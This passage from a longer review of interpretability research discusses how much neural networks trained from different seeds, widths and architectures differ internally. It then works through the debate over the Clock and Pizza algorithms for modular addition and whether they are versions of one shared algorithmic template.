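When the team removed heads one at a time, the unstable ones in later layers tended to matter more to the model's predictions than the stable ones did, though the correlations were small and noisy. So the unstable heads weren't idle parts, which would have failed condition (iii).

Many of the models used the Adam optimizer, and the team trained matching sets with AdamW, a version that steadily shrinks the weights. AdamW made heads considerably more stable across seeds in the deeper models and typically had almost no effect on how well they predicted text. At least some of the variation between seeds is therefore unnecessary for the task.

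### Wider networks

Unit-splitting shows that a wide network can be a narrow one with duplicated units, but training need not produce such networks. Researchers can't pair units one-to-one across layers of different widths, so they have to compare something other than matched units.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared when heads that attend to the immediately preceding word appear during training, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. For each run, Trott plotted the strongest attention to the preceding word at 16 points in training. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared somewhat earlier and attended more strongly to the preceding word.

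These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start low and rise at around the same time will have a high correlation. The models differ in depth as well as width. Trott recorded only where the heads attended, so heads that appeared on the same schedule might still have had different effects on the output.

Even comparing networks that differ only in width can mislead, because the effect of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, depends on width. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) describes two rules for adjusting the learning rate as width changes. Under the first, the hidden layers learn equally well at every width, but the input layer learns less as the network gets wider. Under the second, the input layer learns equally at every width, but changes in the hidden layers'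 activity grow in proportion to width. If a narrow and a wide network have different representations, the difference may come from the rule rather than from width itself.

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that width makes little difference. They trained networks of various architectures and widths. Early in training, the wide networks had the same loss curves and gave the same predictions on individual test examples. On a simple image task, this agreement lasted throughout training. Internal representations were also consistent across large widths.

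Agreement on individual examples matters because it means the networks come close to sharing a task function, as condition (i) requires when S1 sorts by task function. Two networks with the same average accuracy may still compute quite different functions. But the finding covers networks that are already wide, and narrow ones could differ. For instance, in modular addition, width affects which of two proposed algorithms a network resembles.

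### How much variation is normal?

To apply condition (iv), we need to know how much variation is ordinary. We know from experience that watches run a little fast or slow. Nobody has comparable experience of networks, but it is easy to train a network again with a new seed and measure the result.

Trott treats networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds as the simplest population for generalizing about networks. If a claim about one network doesn't hold for the others in this population, it is unlikely to hold more widely. By extension, the spread across seeds could serve as a standard for condition (iv). A difference between two classes of network would then count only if it were clearly larger than the differences between seeds within each class.

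One way to calculate this is the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well groups separate:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a network's average distance from the other members of its own class, and b is its average distance from the members of the other class. If a is 2 and b is 8, the score is 0.75. If a and b are equal, the score is 0, which means the difference between the classes is no greater than the difference between seeds.

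The score is reliable only if the distance is well chosen. If we measured distance by comparing weights directly, rescaling a unit in the |x| network by a factor of a million would put it extremely far from the original. So the distance has to ignore changes that we can already show algebraically to be trivial. What counts as a normal distance also depends on how the networks were trained. Heads vary more between seeds with Adam than with AdamW, so the same difference could count as normal for Adam and abnormal for AdamW.

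A yardstick is also limited because it measures only the size of a difference, while "distinct from" in condition (iv) also concerns the kind of difference. A watch that loses six hours a day is far outside the normal spread, but it may have the same kind of mechanism as other watches, with a very badly adjusted spring.

### Mapping one individual onto another

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins instead ask what sort of mathematical transformation is needed to turn one individual's activity into another's. They developed the idea for brains, where pairing up neurons is hopeless because the estimated number of neurons in the cortex can differ by a factor of two between people.

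In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena, Cao, Yamins and colleagues define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of transformations that maps activity between members of a population as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it contains only some of the other's transformations. For instance, the set of reorderings of units is stricter than the set of linear transformations, because reordering is a special case of taking weighted sums. To test whether a model works like the brains in a population, researchers use this class to map activity from the model to the brains and from the brains to the model. They test both directions because a model may contain everything needed to predict a brain along with a good deal that no brain has.

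The team first tried this on image-processing networks that differed only in seed. They showed 10,000 images to each network, fitted transformations to most of the responses and tested them on the rest. Matching individual units worked worst. Linear transformations worked better, but only moderately well in the middle layers.

The reason was the function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. The sums themselves were close to linearly related between seeds. Applying the function disturbed this relationship, and the next layer's weighted sums restored it. The team therefore undid the function, applied a linear transformation and then reapplied the function. (They could do this because they had used a smooth relative of r. With r itself, every negative sum becomes zero and can't be recovered.) The new transformation predicted other seeds' activity much better than a linear one alone.

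They also tried a far more flexible transformation, a seven-layer network trained on a million responses. It was at most slightly better at predicting activity in the same layer of another seed, and it was worse at distinguishing different layers. In recordings from 31 mice, the methods ranked in much the same order, with unit matching last and an approximate version of the new transformation first. In human brain scans, plain linear transformations did about as well, perhaps because the scans were too coarse to show the function's effect.

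Cao and Yamins's proposal could help with causal abstraction, where Sutter and colleagues doubted that there was a principled way to restrict the alignment map. It suggests allowing only the transformations needed to map between copies of the same network trained from different seeds. This restriction would be based on measurements, but the transformations were used to compare networks with brains, so they may not be the right maps between a network and an algorithm.

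The |x| networks illustrate how much can depend on the population. The original has the activities r(x) and r(−x). The network with the direct path has r(x) and x. Each pair is a linear transformation of the other:

x = r(x) − r(−x)

r(−x) = r(x) − x

These two networks are no more different than two seeds if the seeds in the comparison population normally differ by linear transformations, but they fall outside the normal range if seeds normally differ only by reordering and rescaling. The result therefore depends on which population we compare them with. The test may also miss differences that matter when the networks are damaged, because a linear transformation can match the two networks' activity at one stage even though they produce |x| by different steps.

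Thobani and colleagues admit that differences between seeds may be nothing like differences between animals. This matters less when the aim is to compare trained networks with one another.

### Two kinds in one population

Both proposals assume that the seeds of a network belong to one kind. If they don't, the average distance between seeds is too large to use as a baseline. For example, if five seeds are of one kind and five of another, with a distance of 1 between members of the same kind and 5 between members of different kinds, the average distance over all 45 pairs is about 3.2. A network of a third kind, at a distance of 3 from all ten, would then look like just another seed. Transformations have the same problem, because a set that can map every seed onto every other must also map one kind onto the other.

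There is some evidence that networks differing only in seed can do the same task with different components. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how language models use a neighbouring word to interpret an ambiguous one, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In nine versions of the smallest Pythia model, each trained from a different seed, they looked for the attention head that attended most from the ambiguous word to its neighbour. All nine models improved sharply at about the same point in training, but the head was in layer 3 in roughly half of them and in layer 4 in the others.

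Rivière and Trott suggest that one capability may have several mechanisms even within a single architecture. Location alone is weak evidence for this, since a head in layer 4 could do the same thing as a head in layer 3, one layer later. Unlike Aizawa's tailpipes, which were in the same place but built differently, these heads may differ only in location. Trott found a similar split between layers 3 and 4 for heads that attend to the preceding word. This may be the same finding, because the clue in the test sentences came immediately before the ambiguous word.

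Recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back at each time step, provide better examples. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for one task. It cites a 2024 study in which some networks held information in memory through the timing of a rhythm and others through the rate of activity. The method depended on the training settings as well as the starting weights, so the seed wasn't the only cause.

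The obvious remedy is to look for clusters among the seeds first, and then measure the spread within each cluster. This takes many training runs. If one run in twenty produces a rare kind of network, a set of nine runs will include none of that kind 63% of the time, and a set of fifty will include none about 8% of the time. The clusters may also depend on what researchers compare. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured variation among 3,400 recurrent networks separately in behaviour, internal dynamics and weights, and two networks that are close on one of these can be far apart on another.

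Even a clean split into two clusters wouldn't prove there are two kinds. Left-handed and right-handed people form two fairly distinct groups, but we don't usually think of them as having two different ways of writing. Researchers who find two clusters of seeds still have to work out what the networks in each cluster do, step by step.

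## Clock and Pizza: two proposed algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have worked out in detail what trained networks do. It is also the subject of the strongest published case that small changes to a network can change the algorithm it learns. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms and argues that a network's width and its use of attention affect which one it learns. Later work contests this, including *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, which treats the two as versions of a single algorithm.

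### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition is addition on a scale that wraps around. A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder when we divide a + b by p. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, which allows only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so it is easy to check a network on all of them.

The networks first convert each input into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. At the end, they score every candidate answer c and output the one with the highest score.

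Nobody tells the network that 58 is next to 0. Yet after training, the embeddings often contain circles. If we look at the right two directions in the embedding, all p numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, with the number t at the angle wt, where

w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, the numbers are in their usual order, as on a clock face. With k = 17 and p = 59, each number is 17 places further around the circle than the one before. An embedding can contain several circles with different frequencies.

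A network's seed largely determines which frequencies it uses. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed networks with one hidden layer and showed that frequencies compete within each unit. The winner is the frequency that starts out strongest and with its input and output weights best aligned. Two networks with different frequencies can still use the same algorithm, because changing the frequency only changes the order of the numbers around the circle.

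### Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found the first of the two algorithms in a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. (Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has mastered its training examples.) Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm Clock. It has three steps:

1. Place a and b on the circle, at the angles wa and wb.
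2. Add the two angles.
3. Give each candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

The network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, not as an angle. To add the angles, it has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 8 + 6 on a 12-hour circle, w = 2π/12, or 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

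Attention makes the multiplication possible, because each head multiplies the information it moves by scores that themselves depend on the inputs.

When p is large, a single circle gives the right answer only a slightly higher score than its neighbours. With p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the circle score 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies and added up the scores. The right answer scores highest at every frequency, but the ranking of the wrong answers changes, so the right answer leads by much more in the total.

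Nanda and colleagues found combinations of hidden units whose activity closely followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). In each case the formula explained more than 90% of the variance in activity across inputs. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas that each used one frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, the loss rose significantly, but it fell when they removed everything except those five.

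This is good evidence that the network computes the angle sum. It doesn't explain how the hidden units turn their inputs into that sum, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*.

### Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of one-layer transformer, one with standard attention, as in Nanda and colleagues' network, and one with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight. Because its attention scores don't vary with the input, the constant-attention model can't multiply the two embeddings as Clock requires. It mostly adds them and passes the result to the hidden units.

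The proposed alternative, Pizza, begins with the same circle but continues differently:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Find the average of the two points, which is halfway along the straight line between them.
3. Double the angle of this average point, and score each candidate by how well it matches the result.

For 8 + 6, the average is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210°, the direction of 7 o'clock. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

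The sum 0 + 2 has the same answer, but its average points to 1 o'clock, at 30°. Doubling that angle also gives 60°. The averages of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, running from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of pizza.

Doubling an angle might seem to require multiplication too, but absolute values are enough for a good approximation:

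|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

This calculation gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 as the first coordinate for the average of 8 and 6. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.61 as the second. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63°, close enough to 60° for 2 to score highest. A network can easily compute each absolute value with two hidden units, as the |x| network did.

Trained networks use many more units and double the angle more accurately. Yip and colleagues found that each hidden unit in a constant-attention model responds most strongly to average points in one direction, and mainly raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. The units cover directions all around the circle, and their contributions add up to very nearly the doubled angle. The sum approximates an integral, with each unit supplying one rectangle under the curve. In the model they studied most closely, the approximation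 error was between 3% and 5%. They trained 151 models with different seeds, and in 100 of them every relevant unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, which this account requires.

### Opposite pairs

The two algorithms produce different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in Pizza is the distance of the average point from the centre. For 8 + 6 it is cos 30°, or 0.87, so all the scores shrink slightly and 2 still scores highest. For 1 + 7 it is cos 90°, or 0, because the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Their average is at the centre, so every candidate scores 0. The averages for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 are also at the centre, although the three sums have different answers. Clock can still compute 1 + 7, because it adds 30° and 210° to get 240°, or 8 o'clock.

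Adding more circles doesn't help the network compute 1 + 7 on a 12-hour clock. With any odd frequency, 1 and 7 are still opposite each other. With an even frequency, 1 and 7 share a point, but the candidate answers 2 and 8 also share a point, so the network can't distinguish them.

The repair does work for p = 59. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention model had its main circles at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For 30 + 4, the Pizza factors are:

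| Frequency | Factor for 30 + 4 |
|---|---|
| 17 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 44 | 0.34 |

The first circle is almost useless for this pair, but the other two are enough to identify the right answer, 34. If all three circles count equally, 34 has a total score of 0.90, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 14 and 54, each score 0.82.

The constant-attention model also had a backup circle for each main circle, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. Each backup put numbers close together if they were nearly opposite on its main circle. The backups mattered more early in training, when removing one reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the trained model, accuracy was still 99.7% without them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the model needed them at first and that weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, later removed most of their influence.

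### Evidence that the networks differ

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the network treats its two inputs, a and b. For any candidate answer c, there is a direction in which a small change to the embedding of a raises c's score fastest, and a corresponding direction for b. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine of the angle between these two directions. It is 100% if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated. Zhong and colleagues calculated it from 100 random combinations of a, b and c, and got 99.37% for the constant-attention model and 33.36% for the standard one.

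Pizza predicts a value of 100%, because moving either point has the same effect on their average. But a value near 100% is weak evidence that the constant-attention model uses Pizza, because the model adds the embeddings by design and its gradients would be nearly symmetric whatever it then did with the sum. The standard model's figure also differs somewhat from what Clock predicts. Under the Clock formula, the angle between the two gradients equals the angle between a and b on the circle, so the average value over all pairs should be about 0.

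Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's score depends on the difference between a and b. It is calculated as

average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b / spread among all pairs

where the spread is the standard deviation of the right answer's score. If the difference completely determines the score, as the Pizza formula implies for a single circle, the measure is 0. If the difference is irrelevant, it is close to 1. The constant-attention model had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and the standard model 0.85.

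The low value fits Pizza well. The high value, 0.85, is harder to interpret. The Clock formula always gives the right answer the same score, which would make both spreads zero, so 0.85 describes variation that Clock doesn't predict. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the standard model's scores varied with a + b. They suspect that the model adds the angles almost perfectly but is less precise when it turns the result into scores.

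They also tested the formulas directly on the constant-attention model, using one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the two formulas overlap a great deal, that 75% is about what we would expect from a network that used only Pizza. When Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial scores from the Pizza formula alone, the Clock formula still explained 81% of the variance.

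Finally, Zhong and colleagues kept only certain circles in the embeddings. With one circle, the constant-attention model's accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With the three largest circles, accuracy was 91.4%. (The paper also gives 99.7% for the three main circles and doesn't explain the discrepancy.) The standard model had 100% accuracy with three circles, and with one, its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between a and b. We would expect this pattern if opposite pairs were a problem for the constant-attention model but not for the standard one.

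### Judging by steps or by scores

Most of these measurements don't capture the networks' intermediate steps. Distance irrelevance and variance explained use only the final scores. Gradient symmetricity relates the scores to the embeddings without measuring what happens in between. Removing circles shows that the network relies on them, but not how it uses them.

Zhong and colleagues defined Pizza by its scores. They noted that if a network combines the coordinates of a and b using only weighted sums that treat both numbers alike, the result always contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). Circuits that differ in detail can therefore produce the same pattern, which makes it convenient for classifying many networks, but a network's final scores can also hide the steps that produced them.

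Yip and colleagues found a clear example. They fitted both formulas to the scores of a constant-attention model, the type that should use Pizza. The Clock formula fitted better, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86% for Pizza. But the function r can be split into two parts:

r(x) = ½x + ½|x|

When they counted only what the absolute-value part contributed to the scores, the result reversed, with the Pizza formula explaining 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 85%.

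This happens because most of the hidden units also have a second, weaker frequency, twice as high as the main one. It raises the right answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite, where Pizza is weakest. This makes the total scores look much more like Clock's, even though the network still averages two points and doubles the angle. The model therefore uses Clock if we judge it by its scores, but Pizza with a correction if we judge it by its steps. Polger and Shapiro's recipe would need an S2 based on the steps.

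Direct evidence about the algorithms' steps comes from far fewer networks. Nanda and colleagues provided it for Clock, and Yip and colleagues for Pizza. Zhong and colleagues also traced the weights of one network without an attention layer. For one of its circles, they found 44 hidden units whose combined output closely followed the cosine of the doubled angle. Their much larger survey of how networks change with attention and width relied on gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance.

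### Attention strength and width

To move gradually between their two kinds of transformer, Zhong and colleagues introduced a number called the attention rate, α. The network's attention is then

α × standard attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

They trained one-layer transformers with random attention rates between 0 and 1, first at width 128 and then at widths from 32 to 512. They analysed only networks that were 100% accurate on held-out pairs, so the networks' answers differed very little.

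At low attention rates, most networks with circular embeddings resembled Pizza, and at high rates most resembled Clock. The changeover came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the layers that compute weighted sums more than it helps attention, because each attention score is a single number however wide the network is.

If that is right, a wide enough network might use Pizza even with standard attention. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, they obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%, both typical of Pizza. So standard attention doesn't guarantee Clock, but one success after several attempts is too little evidence to estimate how often wide networks use Pizza.

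It is less clear that the change is abrupt. The paper's summary describes sharp transitions, but the boundaries on its graphs come from dividing the networks at fixed cut-offs, such as a distance irrelevance of 0.6. A cut-off produces two groups even if the networks vary smoothly. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhong and colleagues call the change continuous and suggest that some networks may be hybrids that use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) recalculated both measures using every combination of a, b and c. Networks with constant and standard attention overlapped substantially, and neither measure always separated them.

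Removing attention doesn't always lead to Pizza either. Zhong and colleagues trained simple networks without attention that placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. These had much higher distance irrelevance, and the scores of the one they examined resembled Clock's without quite matching them. Sager and colleagues' networks also had no attention layer and received the two numbers side by side, and all had a distance irrelevance above 0.97, well on the Clock side of the cut-off. Because the Clock and Pizza formulas overlap, Sager and colleagues tested how much more of the variance the two formulas explained together than Clock alone. Adding Pizza explained almost no more, compared with 19 percentage points more for artificial Pizza scores. How a network combines its two inputs therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it has attention.

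The pattern can change within one training run. Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with standard attention, but it gradually faded.

### Several copies, or neither algorithm

A network with three circles runs three copies of its algorithm in parallel, one per circle, and adds their scores. In the network whose weights Zhong and colleagues traced, nearly every hidden unit worked on a single circle, so the copies hardly interfered. The copies all follow the same steps at different frequencies, so it makes little sense to count them as separate algorithms.

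A bigger complication is that most of the networks had no circular embeddings. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34.31% had them. The proportion was about 10% with two layers, 12% with three and 6% with four. Some of the networks without circles arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues didn't work out how the networks without circles add, so the choice between Clock and Pizza applies to only about a third of their successful one-layer networks and a far smaller share of the deeper ones.

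The true share may be somewhat larger, because the test for circles was strict. The four largest components of an embedding had to match perfect waves with an average score of at least 99.5%. A network with slightly distorted circles would have failed the test even if it used Clock or Pizza.

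## Whether the modular addition networks share one algorithm

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm. Their argument requires describing the networks abstractly enough to ignore differences in frequency, attention and depth. Whether it succeeds depends on what each step of that description leaves out, beginning with frequency.

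### Giving every unit the same frequency

Suppose one hidden unit works on a circle with frequency 17 and another on a circle with frequency 1. As the input goes from 0 to 58, the first unit's activity rises and falls 17 times and the second's only once. McCracken and colleagues remove this difference by reading the inputs in a different order. Since 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than twice 59, adding 7 to the input moves it two full turns and one place around the circle. If we read the activity at 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, wrapping around at 59, we get a single slow wave:

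cos(2π × 17 × 7x / 59) = cos(2πx / 59)

They call this remapping. It is legitimate because modular addition doesn't depend on what the numbers are called. Multiplying every number by 7, for instance, turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 14 + 21 = 35, and every other true sum stays true. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, counted the ways to relabel the numbers without making any sum false. We can multiply everything by any number except 0, then add a constant to each input and twice that constant to the answer. For a prime p this gives p(p − 1) relabellings, or 12,656 when p is 113. So a network with one circle at frequency 17 is a network with one circle at frequency 1 and the numbers renamed.

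The relabelling that turns frequency 17 into 1 also turns 3 into 21 and 44 into 13, so it can't give all three of Zhong and colleagues' main circles the same frequency. McCracken and colleagues remap each unit separately, which hides how the frequencies are related. Those relations affect which circles can compensate for another circle's weakness on opposite pairs. But they don't change the algorithm's steps, so they seem a poor reason to call two networks different in kind.

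### Exact and approximate remainders

The proposed common algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about breaking a large modular sum into smaller ones. Take 45 + 56 modulo 91. Since 91 is 7 × 13, we can work with remainders after division by 7 and by 13:

- divided by 7, the inputs leave 3 and 0, so the answer must leave 3
- divided by 13, they leave 6 and 4, so the answer must leave 10

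The only number from 0 to 90 that meets both conditions is 10. The theorem guarantees a unique answer whenever the smaller numbers have no common factor.

Placing numbers around a circle can group them by remainder. Modulo 66, a circle with frequency 11 makes a full turn every six numbers, so 4, 10 and 16 land on the same point. A unit whose only input is the position on this circle responds identically to all three. Mathematicians call such a set of numbers a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, no circle does this exactly, but frequency 11 comes close. Every six numbers make 66/67 of a turn, so 4, 10 and 16 land next to each other. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours like this an approximate coset.

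Their algorithm, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, is really a template:

1. Pick a few frequencies at random.
2. For each frequency, use units with wave-shaped activity to pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer.
3. Add up the scores, so that the candidate that fits best at every frequency wins.

McCracken and colleagues also worked out how many frequencies the template needs. Suppose each frequency contributes a score of cos(w(a + b − c)) to candidate c. With n possible answers and m random frequencies, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

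m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For an even chance (ρ = 0.5) with δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough when n = 59, six when n is a thousand and twelve when n is a million. This number grows with the logarithm of n. The number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically in the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained with constant attention, standard attention or no attention.

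The formula assumes Clock's scores. Pizza's scores contain an extra factor that can shrink almost to zero, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to a Pizza network. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception to the logarithmic pattern, because they use every available frequency, which is 29 for n = 59. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

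The main evidence for the template comes from McCracken and colleagues, who trained networks with one to four layers and found that the input to nearly every first-layer unit was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. Replacing the units with fitted waves usually kept accuracy perfect. To fit the later layers of transformers, they also needed waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, as we would expect if the networks were using something like the theorem.

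The coset description is less informative than it seems. A run of neighbours can be any length, and a wave is positive on about half of its circle, so almost any wave-shaped unit picks out approximate cosets. The substantial finding is that waves appear nearly everywhere. A network that memorized the addition table wouldn't have them, and presumably neither would Zhong and colleagues' networks that arranged the numbers along a line. Zhong and colleagues found circles in only about a third of their successful one-layer transformers, which is hard to reconcile with this finding unless their strict test missed many circles.

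McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They call the earlier findings "different realizations of one algorithmic template", and accept that Pizza and Clock circuits may be very different. So they are proposing a case of multiple realization in which the template is the shared kind. Polger and Shapiro's recipe tests whether the realizers differ in kind, and McCracken and colleagues haven't shown that they do.

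### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a group that includes McCracken, went further and argued that constant and standard attention lead to equivalent representations. They start from the weighted sum that a first-layer unit receives before applying r:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ set where each wave peaks. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, then the whole group of units with that frequency depends on just two quantities:

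cos wa + cos wb

sin wa + sin wb

These are twice the coordinates of Pizza's average point, and they fill a disc when plotted for all pairs of inputs. If φ and ψ vary independently, the group depends on the four quantities cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and one for b.

The disc is a linear projection of the torus, made by adding the two cosines together and the two sines together, and this projection loses information. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both land at the centre of the disc, (0, 0), but on the torus they are different points, (0.87, 0.5, −0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87, −0.5, −0.87).

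Zhong and colleagues' version of Clock predicts that the points form a ring, rather than either of these shapes. In their version, attention has already added the angles, so the first hidden layer should receive waves in a + b. To check, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' own standard-attention networks. Two components explained more than 99% of the variance in a group of its units, which would fit either a ring or a disc, but the points filled a disc, as they did in a constant-attention network.

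To see how general this was, they trained four types of network. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with standard attention. The other two had no attention; one added the embeddings and the other concatenated them. The appendices give 703 networks of each type, although the main text reads as if there were 703 in total. For every hidden unit, they recorded the pair of inputs that made it most active. If a unit's phases are equal, this pair has a = b. They then compared the distributions of these pairs using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions.

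| Types compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Constant and standard attention | 0.02–0.03 |
| Adding network and constant attention | 0.10 |
| Adding network and standard attention | 0.12 |
| Side-by-side network and standard attention | 0.17 |
| Side-by-side network and constant attention | 0.20 |
| Adding network and side-by-side network | 0.29 |

(The range for the two attention types reflects a discrepancy within the paper, which gives 0.0237 in one place and 0.0338 in another.)

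The two attention types are clearly the closest pair. However, the distances pool the units from all the networks of each type, so they don't measure how far apart two networks of the same type usually are. They therefore can't be compared directly with the spread across seeds.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". That is probably right about pure Clock, but too strong if it means that attention does none of the multiplication Clock requires. Their theorem rules out Clock by assuming that units receive separate waves in a and b, so the conclusion depends on how well those waves describe what the units receive. They report in an appendix that a few first-layer units in standard-attention networks also carry a wave in a + b. They describe attention in these networks as a weak non-linearity, which means it does a little of that multiplication.

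They also offer an explanation for Zhong and colleagues' two measures. Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance may only detect whether the phases match, because adding networks, where the phases always match, lie near one extreme on both measures and side-by-side networks lie near the other. The two attention types were fairly close on distance irrelevance, about 0.21 apart, but 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity. The paper's own table labels the 0.78 gap a very strong difference, though its text calls the two types very close. The way inputs change the attention scores affects gradient symmetricity but may not show in the peaks of hidden units, so the two attention types could differ more than the table of distances suggests.

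### A disagreement about facts and another about names

Part of this dispute is about what the networks compute, specifically whether attention in a standard transformer adds the angles or mostly passes on separate information about a and b for the hidden units to combine. The evidence now favours the second account. Nanda and colleagues' original findings fit it well, since the angle sum they reported was in the hidden units' activity after r, where it would appear on either account.

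One of Zhong and colleagues' results is harder to explain. When they removed all but one circle from a standard-attention network, its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between a and b. A network that used only a disc should have failed on pairs where a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. The few units with waves in a + b might handle those pairs, or the hidden units might apply a correction like the one Yip and colleagues found under constant attention. Researchers could tell which by removing the waves in a + b and checking whether the network starts to fail on those pairs.

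The other part of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on what every unit does. Nobody denies that side-by-side networks have a torus where adding networks have a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still say that both run the same algorithm, because both approximate the same mapping from a torus to a circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)

Substituting the cosines and sines of a and b gives the formula for adding angles. The side-by-side network approximates this formula from all four coordinates, while the adding network arrives at it through the disc. Whether we call these two algorithms or one algorithm divided into steps in two ways is a question of classification, and we can't settle it by measuring the units further.

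The side-by-side networks are also hard to classify as Clock or Pizza. They have no attention, yet Zhong and colleagues found that one of them had scores resembling Clock's. This is because the torus keeps opposite pairs apart, so the scores needn't depend on the difference between a and b. These networks may come closer to adding angles cleanly than the transformers that gave Clock its name.

Researchers in 2026 still use the name Clock, often loosely. Riemenschneider and Frank describe the standard transformer as running Clock, though they note in a footnote that other algorithms may emerge. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, describes it the same way while noting McCracken and colleagues' unified account. Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had reported a confusing mixture of all frequencies for this task. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power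 of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵. When Nguyen put the numbers in order of their exponents, the embedding had only four main frequencies, and 97% of the hidden units responded mainly to one frequency.

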